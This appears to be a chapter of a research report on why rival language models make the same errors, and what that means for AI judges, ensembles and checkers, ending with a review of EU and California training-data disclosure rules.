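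Newer tests can also avoid some of the old faults. In September 2026, Epoch introduced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so the test doesn't rely on an answer key that could contain errors. The problem statements could still contain errors, and Epoch had AI translate 18 of them into Lean, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* also warns that published solutions may end up in later models' training data, and in October OpenAI published more than 700 proofs that solved many of the problems.

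Replacing a benchmark removes the leaked questions but often leaves the scoring rule and the method of collecting tasks unchanged. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, like those in SWE-bench Verified, came from the histories of software projects, and the new benchmark had many of the same faults. When a leading developer recommends a new benchmark, its rivals may switch to it, making it another common target.

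Private tests give better protection if each company measures different things. OpenAI uses internal benchmarks alongside public ones, and rivals can't aim at tests they have never seen. Common targets have not made the leading models uniform. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Claude models do comparatively well on software and comparatively badly on mathematics. But two models with different strengths can still miss many of the same questions.

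## How much of the agreement in error comes from shared inputs

Two rival models can miss the same questions even if their developers share no contractors, methods, text or benchmarks. Some questions are hard no matter how a model is trained. An error in the answer key causes every model that answers correctly to be marked wrong. Accurate models may also come to represent the world in similar ways. Any estimate of how much shared inputs contribute must first account for these other explanations.

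### Some questions are hard for every model

Ghanem's point that separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs goes back to Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). The same reasoning applies to language models.

Let d be the chance that a separately built model gets a particular question wrong. Two such models both miss that question with probability d × d. Averaging over all questions gives

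P(both wrong) = mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d

The second step rearranges the definition of variance. The first term is the rate that independent errors would produce, so the variance of difficulty is the covariance in Ghanem's formula. This variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every question is equally hard.

In the first section's example, models err half the time on a fifth of the questions and never on the rest. Each model's error rate, the mean of d, is 10%, so if errors were independent, two models would both miss 1% of questions. The variance of d adds 4 percentage points, so they both miss 5%. The error correlation, ρ, is 0.44, about what Chen measured between different models on MMLU-Pro. On yes-or-no questions, a majority of three such models would still be wrong 10% of the time, because the majority would be wrong on half of the questions where each model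 errs half the time. If each model instead had a 10% chance of error on every question, the majority would be wrong on only 2.8%.

Difficulty could also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared error. Suppose two developers share nothing, and their older models each err half the time on the hardest fifth of questions and 10% of the time on the rest, which gives a ρ of 0.17. If their newer models stop missing the easier questions but do no better on the hard ones, ρ rises to 0.44. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse.

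Difficulty of this kind does not by itself explain why two models choose the same wrong option. The question must also contain a wrong option that most models are prone to choose.

Shared text can itself make a question difficult. Suppose all questions are equally hard, but the public web is misleading about 20% of them, and models trained on it get those wrong half the time. Two such models would each be wrong on 10% of all questions, and both would be wrong on 5%. A third model, trained on text that misleads about a different, random 20%, would be wrong together with either of them on only 1%. If the original 20% were instead inherently hard, that figure would stay at 5% even with different training text. The first two models' answers would look the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them whether different text would reduce the shared errors.

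### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose two models independently err on 10% of four-option questions, and 5% of the entries in the answer key are wrong. If neither model ever picks the option that a faulty entry lists as correct, the benchmark will show a correlation (ρ) of 0.31 between their errors. The models will also seem to give the same wrong answer on 74% of the questions they both miss, compared with 33% under a correct key. At a true error rate of 30%, the same faulty entries would raise this share only from 33% to 41%. Faulty keys therefore distort measured agreement most for the accurate models whose shared errors cause the most concern.

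A scoring rule can have a similar effect if it measures a different quantity from the one the models estimate. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models to supply starting estimates for statistical regressions with little data. Over 34 estimates, Claude's errors correlated at 0.96 and 0.97 with those of the two Gemini models, whose errors correlated at 0.99 with each other. Part of this correlation seems to arise because a regression measures a factor's effect with the other factors held fixed, which can differ greatly from how the outcome varies with that factor alone. When the researchers removed this difference from the errors, the correlations fell on real data but persisted in a randomized stress test.

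### Fifteen models estimate the same quantities

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, November 2026) separated several of these explanations in a study of numerical estimates. The researchers gave 15 open models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. Most models answered each question about 350 times. The researchers measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high counts as +1 and one ten times too low as −1.

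These errors are more informative than right-or-wrong marks because their sign shows the direction of each mistake. The average signed errors of two models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83. They would have been uncorrelated if hard questions had only scattered the models' estimates more widely around the truth, because two models would then have erred in opposite directions as often as in the same one.

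Some of that correlation came from a few questions with enormous or tiny answers. Some also came from the tendency of all 15 models to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Such a tendency can correlate errors even between models with no relevant knowledge, since two models that answered "a million" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. After the researchers removed this trend, the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69, depending on how they treated extreme values, so something else was pushing the models' estimates in the same direction on the same questions.

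Errors in the answer key don't explain most of the models' shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 questions on which the models largely agreed with one another but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. Removing these questions reduced the models' typical shared error by only 5.3%. The researchers could independently check four of the flagged answers, and the models were right on all four. The 5.3% figure may be too high, because the filter can't distinguish a faulty key entry from a mistake all the models share, or too low, because it misses faulty entries on questions where the models disagreed.

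A model's family also made little difference. The correlation was 0.833 for models from the same family and 0.825 for models from different ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Models of the same generation were somewhat more alike (0.871 compared with 0.824), but this was one of many exploratory tests, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. The lack of a clear family effect is as ambiguous as the small company effect on HELM, because all 15 models may already share the inputs that matter.

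Fortuna and Bertalanič say that their data do not identify the cause, and they name similar training text and the construction of the questions as candidates. Combining 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced their disagreement by 93% but left their shared error unchanged. Mixing five models of similar accuracy produced 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The models tested had at most 72 billion weights and answered without extended reasoning, so frontier models might behave differently.

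### Shared error depends on what counts as independent

Studies that use multiple-choice questions have to assume how often AI models would agree without a common cause. This assumption is called a null model. Kim et al. and Goel et al. used null models that account for the number of options or the models' accuracy but treat every question as equally hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested what happens when the null model accounts for difficulty. Nikhil Garg also worked on the leaderboard study by Kim et al.

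They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability and each question two numbers of its own:

P(correct) = Φ(a × ability + b)

Here b is how easy the question is, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. The researchers estimated these numbers from the models' answers, subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results, and correlated the differences between models. A positive correlation means that two models succeed and fail together more often than ability and difficulty predict.

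On HELM and the Hugging Face leaderboard, adding difficulty to the null model made the excess correlations much smaller, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. In their main analysis, Jo and colleagues gave each answer option its own difficulty, so the null model also accounts for wrong options that most models tend to choose.

This suggests that hard questions explain most of what the earlier studies found, but it may overstate the effect of difficulty, because the null model estimates difficulty from the same errors it is supposed to explain. If every model in a study misses the same ten questions because of the same bad web pages, the null model will rate those ten as very hard and show no excess correlation.

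A second experiment shows that this happens in practice. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models from HELM, the excess correlation between the models' errors was no more than noise. It appeared once they added other companies' models, because some of those succeeded where OpenAI's failed, so the shared failures could no longer be explained by questions that were hard for every model. The same happened with 40 random forests, a simple type of prediction model, that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. Their errors looked correlated only after the researchers added other types of model and 25 artificial ones with independent errors.

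A shared error is therefore hardest to detect when every model in the study has it. Jo and colleagues also prove that a null model with enough hidden features can explain any pattern of joint errors as independent. In the extreme case, it specifies which models will answer each question correctly, so no agreement is left unexplained. The data alone therefore can't determine the right null model, and researchers have to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement to treat as compatible with independent errors.

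Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the monoculture among the Hugging Face models is real. When they described each model by two abilities instead of one, the models formed two clusters. These matched the models' contributors, families and development methods, but not their overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. The HELM models differed along a single dimension, close to overall accuracy, which leaves open whether their monoculture is real. Jo and colleagues suggest that HELM lacks diversity because it contains only closed models, but this explanation is doubtful because their description of the data mentions open ones.

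The appropriate null model also depends on the purpose. A person who wants a second opinion needs to know how often both models are wrong, regardless of whether difficulty or a shared dataset is responsible. A developer deciding whether to pay for different training data needs to know which of the two is responsible.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for tempting options differently. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer. On average, pairs still agreed more than this baseline predicts, by roughly 0.09 to 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. But the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so it does not allow for some questions being harder than others. In the example where a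 fifth of questions are hard, two independent models would score 0.14 on this scale if they chose the same wrong answer half the time. Differences in difficulty alone could therefore produce a result of this size.

Their main finding is harder to explain by question difficulty. If difficulty were the only cause, equally accurate pairs of models should all share errors to about the same degree. They measured the patterns that two models' answers to open-ended requests had in common by testing how well a program could compress the answers together, and adjusted for how often each character occurs. The pairs with the least in common had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. This is only an association, and it doesn't show which part of training produces both the common patterns and the common mistakes.

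In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 open and commercial models on six prediction tasks. The models were clearly similar, but it was rare for a person to have no chance with any of them. Rewording the prompt also produced some variety, even within a single model. The results fit Chen's finding that correlation between pairs of models is a poor guide to how often all of them fail together.

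### Convergence on the truth and convergence on the text

More capable models may also represent things internally in similar ways because they are all learning about the same world. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They checked whether an item's nearest neighbours in one model were also its nearest neighbours in another. More capable language models matched image models more closely, although the language models had learned from text and the image models from pictures.

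The match was still only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot. In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić objected that common measures of similarity rise with the size of a network, regardless of what it has learned. After they corrected for size, most of the convergence in how networks arrange items overall disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

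Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains shared correct answers better than shared errors. It would explain shared errors only if models also converged on something false. They might converge on the picture of the world in public text, which includes popular misconceptions along with facts. In that case, convergence would be one way that shared data cause shared errors. Models might also share a preference for simple patterns, as Huh and colleagues think deep networks do. Every model could then wrongly apply a rule to an exception, whatever text its developer had used, and none of the four shared inputs would be the cause.

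Kim and colleagues mention later studies that translated one model's internal representations into another's. They suggest, but did not test, that similar internal representations may explain the errors on their leaderboards.

### Experiments that change how models are trained

Comparing models trained in different ways avoids some of the trouble with null models, because the models answer the same questions, which are equally hard for all of them. In the best-known comparison of this kind, *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk collected or trained 82 image classifiers and compared a standard one, ResNet-50, with increasingly different alternatives. They mostly used models that classified 74% to 78% of the images correctly, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result.

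Models that differed only in their random starting point shared the most errors. They shared fewer when they differed in training settings, fewer still when they differed in architecture or training objective, and fewest when they differed in dataset. ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of the images correctly, and ALIGN, which was trained on other data with another objective, classified 75.5% correctly. Together they reached 83.4%. CLIP, which also learned from separately collected data, did better than ResNet-50 on human-made objects and worse on nature, so changing the data changed the kinds of mistakes a model made.

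The comparison shows that equally accurate models can make quite different errors, but it does not isolate the effect of the dataset, because the models that shared the fewest errors tended to differ in both data and objective. Earlier studies had suggested that accurate models make similar errors, since strong image models rarely missed images that weaker ones got right. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspected that this was because the strongest models had all learned in similar ways from similar data. The same may now be true of leading language models. If so, their shared errors will look like an unavoidable result of hard questions until someone builds an equally good model from different material.

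Controlled pretraining experiments have begun to vary language models' training data, but mostly to study outcomes other than shared errors. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and one of eight other languages. Their internal representations of English differed by more than a change of random starting point would cause, even when the English documents were identical and the amount of English was the same. Sharing some training text therefore doesn't make two models represent it identically, but models with different representations can still give the same answers.

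### The evidence for each shared input

No study so far supports an estimate of what percentage of the errors shared by rival frontier models comes from shared inputs. The table shows the best evidence for each input, including results from earlier sections.

| Shared input | How it could make errors coincide | Best evidence | Does it show a cause? | Does it compare rival developers' models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
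| Human-data contractors | The same workers, instructions or resold datasets | Mercor's data improved one of Alibaba's models | Only that a contractor's data can change a model | No |
| Preference training | Common biases among raters, and training that amplifies models' existing leanings | Error correlation rose after DPO in the study by Begin and colleagues | Partly, because they compared successive versions of a model | No, only copies of the same model |
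| Public data and text written by other models | The same false claims, gaps and filters | Bommasani and colleagues compared small models with shared and separate records | Yes, for small models | No |
| Benchmarks | Scoring rules that reward guessing, and faults that developers select for | OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models all reproduced material from SWE-bench Verified | No, it shows leaked questions rather than shared mistakes | Yes |

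The evidence is strongest for public data. The experiment with shared records varied the suspected cause directly, and the image models show a similar pattern at a larger scale. Almost every developer of a frontier model also collects the public web, whereas contractors' customer lists are incomplete and the overlap in preference training is unknown. But studies that compare pairs of models can detect only inputs that some pairs share and others don't. They can't distinguish errors caused by an input that all the models share from errors caused by hard questions, so the small effects of sharing a company or model family are weak evidence of the web's total influence.

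### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could replace the null model with pairs of real models that share no inputs. They would prepare two versions of each input: two bodies of text, two contractors with their own workers and instructions, two methods of preference training, and two benchmarks for choosing the final model. The two bodies of text would have to come from different kinds of source, such as books and web pages, because two large random samples of the web would contain the same popular mistakes.

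There are 16 ways to combine these versions. The researchers would train two models for each combination, starting from different random weights, for a total of 32. Sixteen pairs of models would share all four inputs and 32 pairs would share none. The pairs that share only some inputs would show what each input adds, alone or together with others. All the models would answer new questions in their own words. The researchers would grade the answers against an expert-checked key and record which wrong answer each model gave.

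Suppose every model were wrong on 10% of questions, and both models in a pair were wrong on 4% when they shared no inputs and on 7% when they shared all of them. Of those 7 percentage points, 1 would come from independent errors (10% of 10%) and 3 from difficulty and anything else the two versions still had in common. The remaining 3 would come from the shared inputs. If pairs that shared only the text were both wrong on 6%, the text alone would account for 2 of those 3 points.

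Thirty-two pretraining runs would be expensive, so the models would probably be small, and the proportions might differ in frontier models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a way to reduce the cost by running many experiments within a single training run and testing whether they affect one another. To study shared text, researchers could invent several thousand harmless false claims, each serving as a small experiment, and plant some in both models' training text, some in only one model's and some in neither. They could then measure how often both models give the same wrong answer when the claim was planted in both, compared with when it was planted in neither.

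## What shared errors mean for models that check one another

Whatever their cause, shared errors make models less reliable at checking one another. Developers rely on models for this work because human experts are slow and expensive. Models now grade answers to benchmark questions, stand in for human raters in preference training and review code that other models wrote.

### A judge that makes the same mistake

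Suppose a model has to grade another model's answers without an answer key. In the simplest case, the judge answers each question itself and marks the other answer correct if the two match. The score is then just the rate at which the two models agree:

judged accuracy = P(both right) + P(both give the same wrong answer)

Such a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself, and rejects a right answer to a question that it gets wrong. The table shows both effects for a strong model, right on 90% of four-option questions, and a weak one, right on 70%. In the first two rows, both models are wrong on the same 8% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 6% of all questions.

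| Judge | Model it grades | Wrong answers it accepts | Right answers it rejects | True accuracy | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | 6% | 2% | 70% | 74% |
| Weak | Strong | 6% | 22% | 90% | 74% |
| Strong, with independent errors | Weak | 1% | 7% | 70% | 64% |

The strong judge gives the weak model four points too many, and the weak judge gives the strong model 16 points too few. As a result, the two models give each other the same score, although their accuracy differs by 20 points. In the last row, the judge underrates the weak model. A judge of this kind whose errors were independent would underrate any model that is right more than half the time, because it would wrongly reject more answers than it wrongly accepted. If a judge of this kind overrates such a model, the two must be making some of the same mistakes.

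Kim and colleagues found this on their two leaderboards when they used the most accurate model from each company or architecture as a judge, with its answers in place of the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Some judges were especially generous to models from their own company. The researchers recommend using questions with known answers to correct the scores each judge gives each model, so the judge doesn't fully replace the answer key.

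In practice, most judges read an answer and decide whether it is right, so they might notice an error they would have made themselves. Goel and colleagues tested judges of this kind by giving 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, once with multiple-choice options and once without. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate CAPA, their measure of similarity, for each pair of judge and model.

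One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, ranked two models in the wrong order. It marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but on the multiple-choice version the small Qwen model had been right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

The bias also extended to similar models from other families. The correlation between the scores a judge gave models and their similarity to the judge was 0.84 on average. Much of this arose because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble good judges. Adjusting for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A leaderboard that only stops a judge from grading itself will therefore still favour models that resemble the judge.

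### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

A shared error does more lasting harm when the judge's verdicts become training data. Goel and colleagues studied this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. They used Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong set-up, which trains a larger student model on a smaller supervisor's labels. The supervisor has already been trained on the task, so it may have learned things that the student hasn't.

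| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student after training on correct labels instead | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also learned all that the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

The student outperformed its supervisor because it did not copy every mistake. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained by the supervisor was right 71.9% of the time. It also learned from the supervisor, correctly answering 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels still got wrong.

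Both effects need the two models to differ. If they make the same mistake, the supervisor's label reinforces the student's wrong answer. Students improved more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. But the correlation weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so similarity explains much less of the improvement than the first figure suggests. The largest student had only nine billion weights. Goel and colleagues point out that neither of their experiments establishes a cause, because that would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

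### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

A user could ask many models and take the most common answer instead of trusting one judge. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tried this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), using 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and legal experts reviewed them.

| | Accuracy |
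|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
| Vote of 15 models with the same average accuracy and independent errors | about 98% |
| Questions that at least one model got right | 98.4% |

The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model to trust, though anyone who knew the best model would have done better using it alone. The weak models lowered the vote's accuracy, but they don't explain the whole shortfall, because a vote of equally weak models with independent errors would have been right about 98% of the time.

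When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found for pairs of models on HELM. If the 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and two models picking wrong options at random would average 67%. The vote is therefore better evidence than the 87% that the models fail together.

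Some of these failures came from the test, so using different models would not have solved them. Two of the ten hardest questions were about a resolution whose text the models didn't have, and another was about a court ruling too recent for their training data. One had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

### What a second model still catches

A second model can still reveal errors that only the first one makes, and errors where both give different wrong answers. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of four-option questions. The last column below assumes an error correlation, ρ, of 0.42, which Chen measured between different models of similar accuracy. It also assumes the 60% agreement on wrong answers from HELM.

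| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 1% | 4.8% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Answers that differ | 18.7% | 12.3% |
| Error rate when the answers match | 0.4% | 3.3% |

A user who accepts only matching answers reduces the error rate from 10% to 3.3% and has to look into about one question in eight. That is a large improvement for one extra query per question, though eight times as many errors go undetected as with independent models. The user catches most wrong guesses at obscure facts, such as rare birthdays.

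Checks that don't depend on a model's knowledge can catch shared errors too. In the Colombian test, about half of the legal provisions that models cited were wrong or didn't exist. Searching the statute book would expose an invented law even if all 15 models cited it.

Giving the judge a correct answer also helps. For 737 questions that required written answers, Manrique and colleagues gave two AI judges an expert's answer to compare with each model's. The resulting ranking of the models closely matched that of human experts who didn't know which model had written which answer (a rank correlation above 0.88). One of the judges, GLM 5.2, was among the models being ranked, but it still finished behind four others. The experts only had to write 737 answers instead of grading all 11,055 of the models' answers. This works for tests and audits, but ordinary users rarely have the correct answer.

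### Measuring whether a checker is independent

Buyers often treat a different company name as proof of independence, and formal standards can encourage this. Ghanem discusses IEEE 1012, a software verification standard with criteria for whether the checking organisation is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two organisations can meet all three criteria and still license the same AI model.

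He proposes measuring the pair of models directly:

coincident-failure ratio = share of the builder's own flaws that the checker misses / share of independently planted flaws that it misses

A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If a checker misses 30% of the flaws people planted in a program but 60% of those the builder model wrote, the ratio is 2. The planted flaws need to be of the same kinds as the builder's and about as hard to find, or the ratio will also reflect those differences.

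Automated systems found 54 of 63 synthetic vulnerabilities in the final of DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, according to Ghanem. But a company can't tell from a good score on planted flaws alone how many flaws such a system would find in code written by a closely related model.

The main difficulty is finding enough questions or programs with known faults. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, a test of 1,000 questions should produce about 10 joint errors if their errors are independent and 48 if they are partly shared, as in the table above. If each is wrong on only 1%, independent errors would coincide about once in 10,000 questions. Testing whether models fail together therefore takes more questions as the models improve. A company would also have to repeat the test for each pair of models and each new version.

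A program that analyses code by fixed rules, or a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, may offer more independence than another language model. Neither is trained on public text, so neither picks up the builder's habits from it. These tools cover only certain kinds of fault, though, and a proof can't show that the specification is wrong. People can also provide an independent check, but Ghanem notes that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

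### Choosing models by accuracy and correlation together

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, February 2026) proved that someone who can pay for five models should choose the five most accurate if the models' errors are independent. When errors are correlated, the paper proposed starting with the most accurate model and repeatedly adding the one whose answers provide the most information about the right answer, given the answers of the models already chosen.

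In a test on medical exam questions converted to yes-or-no form, the method had 12 models to choose from. It picked GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, then one model each from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Google. Choosing by accuracy alone would have put four OpenAI models in the group.

| | Error rate, medical questions | Error rate, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | about 16.9% | about 15.0% |
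| Most accurate models, chosen by accuracy alone | 17.0% (five models) | 14.9% (six models) |
| Models chosen by the new method | 16.3% (five models) | 14.1% (six models) |

The improvement is small. On the medical questions, five models chosen by accuracy did no better than the best one alone, and five chosen by the new method removed about one error in 28 but needed around five times as many queries as a single model. Choosing models this way also requires thousands of questions with known answers. With too many models, most combinations of answers become too rare to learn from, and using all 13 available models on MMLU raised the error rate to about 17.1%.

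Choosing models mainly for their differences worked less well. A rival method that penalized similar answers soon added models that answered only 66% or 67% of the medical questions correctly, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

In this experiment, switching to another company's model made more difference than it did on HELM or in Chen's tests. For the medical questions, the correlation between models' hidden scores (the kind Chen also estimated) was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. But the pool included several closely related OpenAI models, such as GPT-4.1 and its "mini" and "nano" versions, and avoiding near-copies like these is easier than finding two companies whose best models make independent errors.

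Turkmen and colleagues also calculated how far adding models can help. If all models have the same error rate e and every pair has the same hidden-score correlation r, even the best way of combining unlimited numbers of them leaves an error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √r)

Here Φ converts a score on the standard bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. For models that are wrong 20% of the time, the limit is 3% if r is 0.2. It is about 13% if r is 0.55, the average for the medical questions. If r is 0.9, the average for a set of film reviews in the same study, the limit is about 19%, so adding more models would barely reduce the error rate.

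### Predicting shared failure from ordinary answers

A method that needs no answer key would be much cheaper to use. The compression test that Tieman and Markou published in September 2026 needs only two models' answers to open-ended requests. A compression program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two answers have patterns in common, the program can store them together in less space than it needs for both separately:

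distance = (compressed length of both together − shorter compressed length) / longer compressed length

If two answers each compress to 1,000 bytes and compress together to 1,700, the distance is 0.7. If the second answer added nothing new, the distance would be close to zero.

The distance also depends on which characters the models use, so the researchers scrambled each answer 20 times and removed the part of the distance they could predict from the scrambled versions. Pairs that were further apart shared slightly more errors than closer pairs before this correction, but fewer after it.

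Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the rank correlation between the corrected distance and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, though on six of them the interval for the individual benchmark included zero. It was strongest on two very hard benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam (−0.452) and GPQA-Diamond (−0.340).

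A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks, so the distance is a poor basis for approving a particular pair of models. It could help narrow a long list before a proper test of joint errors. The researchers collected 50 answers to each of 100 requests, or 5,000 per model, which is affordable for a company but not for a casual user. They leave open whether groups of models chosen this way perform better.

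### Training models to make different errors

Selection is limited to models that already exist. In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (November 2026), Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold asked whether a developer can use a single dataset to train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Their results are mathematical and apply to yes-or-no classification.

They distinguish two reasons why models fail together. The first is that the data lack something every model needs. If a group makes up 0.1% of loan applicants, a random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on the sample may then reject the same qualified people. Retraining on that sample won't help, because it doesn't contain the information the models need. The developer would need a sample of about 4,600 applicants to bring the chance of missing the group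 below 1%.

The second reason is chance in the training process, such as the random starting weights. Retraining on the same data can help here. Cohen and colleagues show that the probability that all the models fail on a case shrinks exponentially with the number of models. This holds if a single run usually gets the case right and if runs with the same random choices give stable answers across different samples. Guaranteeing that stability takes so much data that they usually prefer to split the data and train each model on a separate part.

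Splitting the training data usually makes each model less accurate, because each learns from less. Under some conditions, though, two models trained on separate halves can both be wrong on the same input less often than one model trained on all the data is wrong. The theorem behind this assumes that the labels are correct and that at least one rule the model can learn makes no errors.

Web text doesn't meet the first condition, and splitting it at random would leave widespread false claims in both halves. A frontier developer that wanted a checker with different errors would need to train it on text from different kinds of sources and accept that it might be weaker. A somewhat less accurate model can still be the better check if its errors are independent.

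Making models deliberately different might work even better than making them independent. Ghanem cites Littlewood and Miller, who showed that programs developed by deliberately different methods can fail together less often than independent ones would, but only if each method is strong where the other is weak.

### Separate raters, data and reward models for the checker

A developer could also pretrain the checking model on its usual text and separate only the later stages of training, such as by giving the checking model its own raters or reward model. No published experiment seems to have compared a checking model trained this way with one that shared raters or a reward model with the model it checks, so the case for this remedy rests on reasoning about how the training works.

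In the earlier example of a biased checklist, raters from one contractor preferred an invented figure to an admission that nobody knows. If the developer trains its checker mostly on the same contractor's ratings, the checker will approve the invented figures it should catch. A checker trained on ratings from people who were given different instructions could flag them. The developer has to pay for this second set of ratings, and probably has to pay extra if it wants to be sure that no one else trains on them.

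Separate raters would not remove biases that most people have. AllenAI and OpenAssistant developed their reward models separately, yet both models favoured confident wrong answers. To address such biases, a developer would do better to change the instructions or give the raters a way to look up the facts.

Developers may catch more errors if they check answers with a different reward model from the one used in training. Suppose a developer generates many answers, keeps those that its reward model scores highly and trains on them. Every wrong answer in that set has already received a high score, so using the same reward model as a final check would catch almost none of them. A second reward model would catch some if it had different weaknesses. Training one costs much less than a second round of pretraining, but the main model and the checker would still share any errors they learned from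 the same text.

### What developers disclose

Anyone who wants a checker with separate data or raters first has to find out what each developer used. Two laws now require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for these summaries. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to publish "high-level" information about their training data since January 2026.

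Compliance in Europe started slowly. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI and Google released new models in 2025 with only very brief descriptions of their training data. Maynard's *EU AI Act Training Transparency* compared the first summaries to follow the template, which covered 11 models from seven providers but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. All three have since published summaries, including one from xAI for Grok 4.5.

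Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and developers that don't comply risk fines. By then, AIAL had assessed 39 summaries and found 20 missing. It has now found 80 summaries, and 46 models lack one. The number missing probably rose because AIAL examined more models. Published summaries can also be hard to find, and AIAL came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's partly by accident.

The summaries published so far give little detail. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade them, and they write in Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that open-source developers are ahead. The template also lets providers report the size of their data in three broad bands, which reveal little about how much text two developers have in common.

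California's law is weaker still. It doesn't define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published documents by the deadline, while xAI sued to have the law declared unconstitutional. OpenAI's document is a short summary that touches on each of the 12 required categories, and Anthropic's is more structured. Both are general and leave out details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Other developers may well copy them, since Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) reports that many appeared to be waiting to see what the leading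 companies would publish.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has no legal force, but it covers more than training data. IBM's high score in 2025 shows that a company can disclose far more than its competitors and stay in business.

| What a user would need to know about two models | What the leading developers had published by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whether they trained on the same web pages | Some name Common Crawl, usually without the version, and none lists the sites its own crawlers visited |
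| Whether the same contractors supplied both developers | General terms such as "vendors" or "contractors", without names |
| Whether their raters followed similar instructions | Mentions of human ratings, without the full instructions |
| Whether they trained on a rival's output | OpenAI mentions third-party models without naming them |
| Whether they miss the same questions | Overall benchmark scores, which don't show this |

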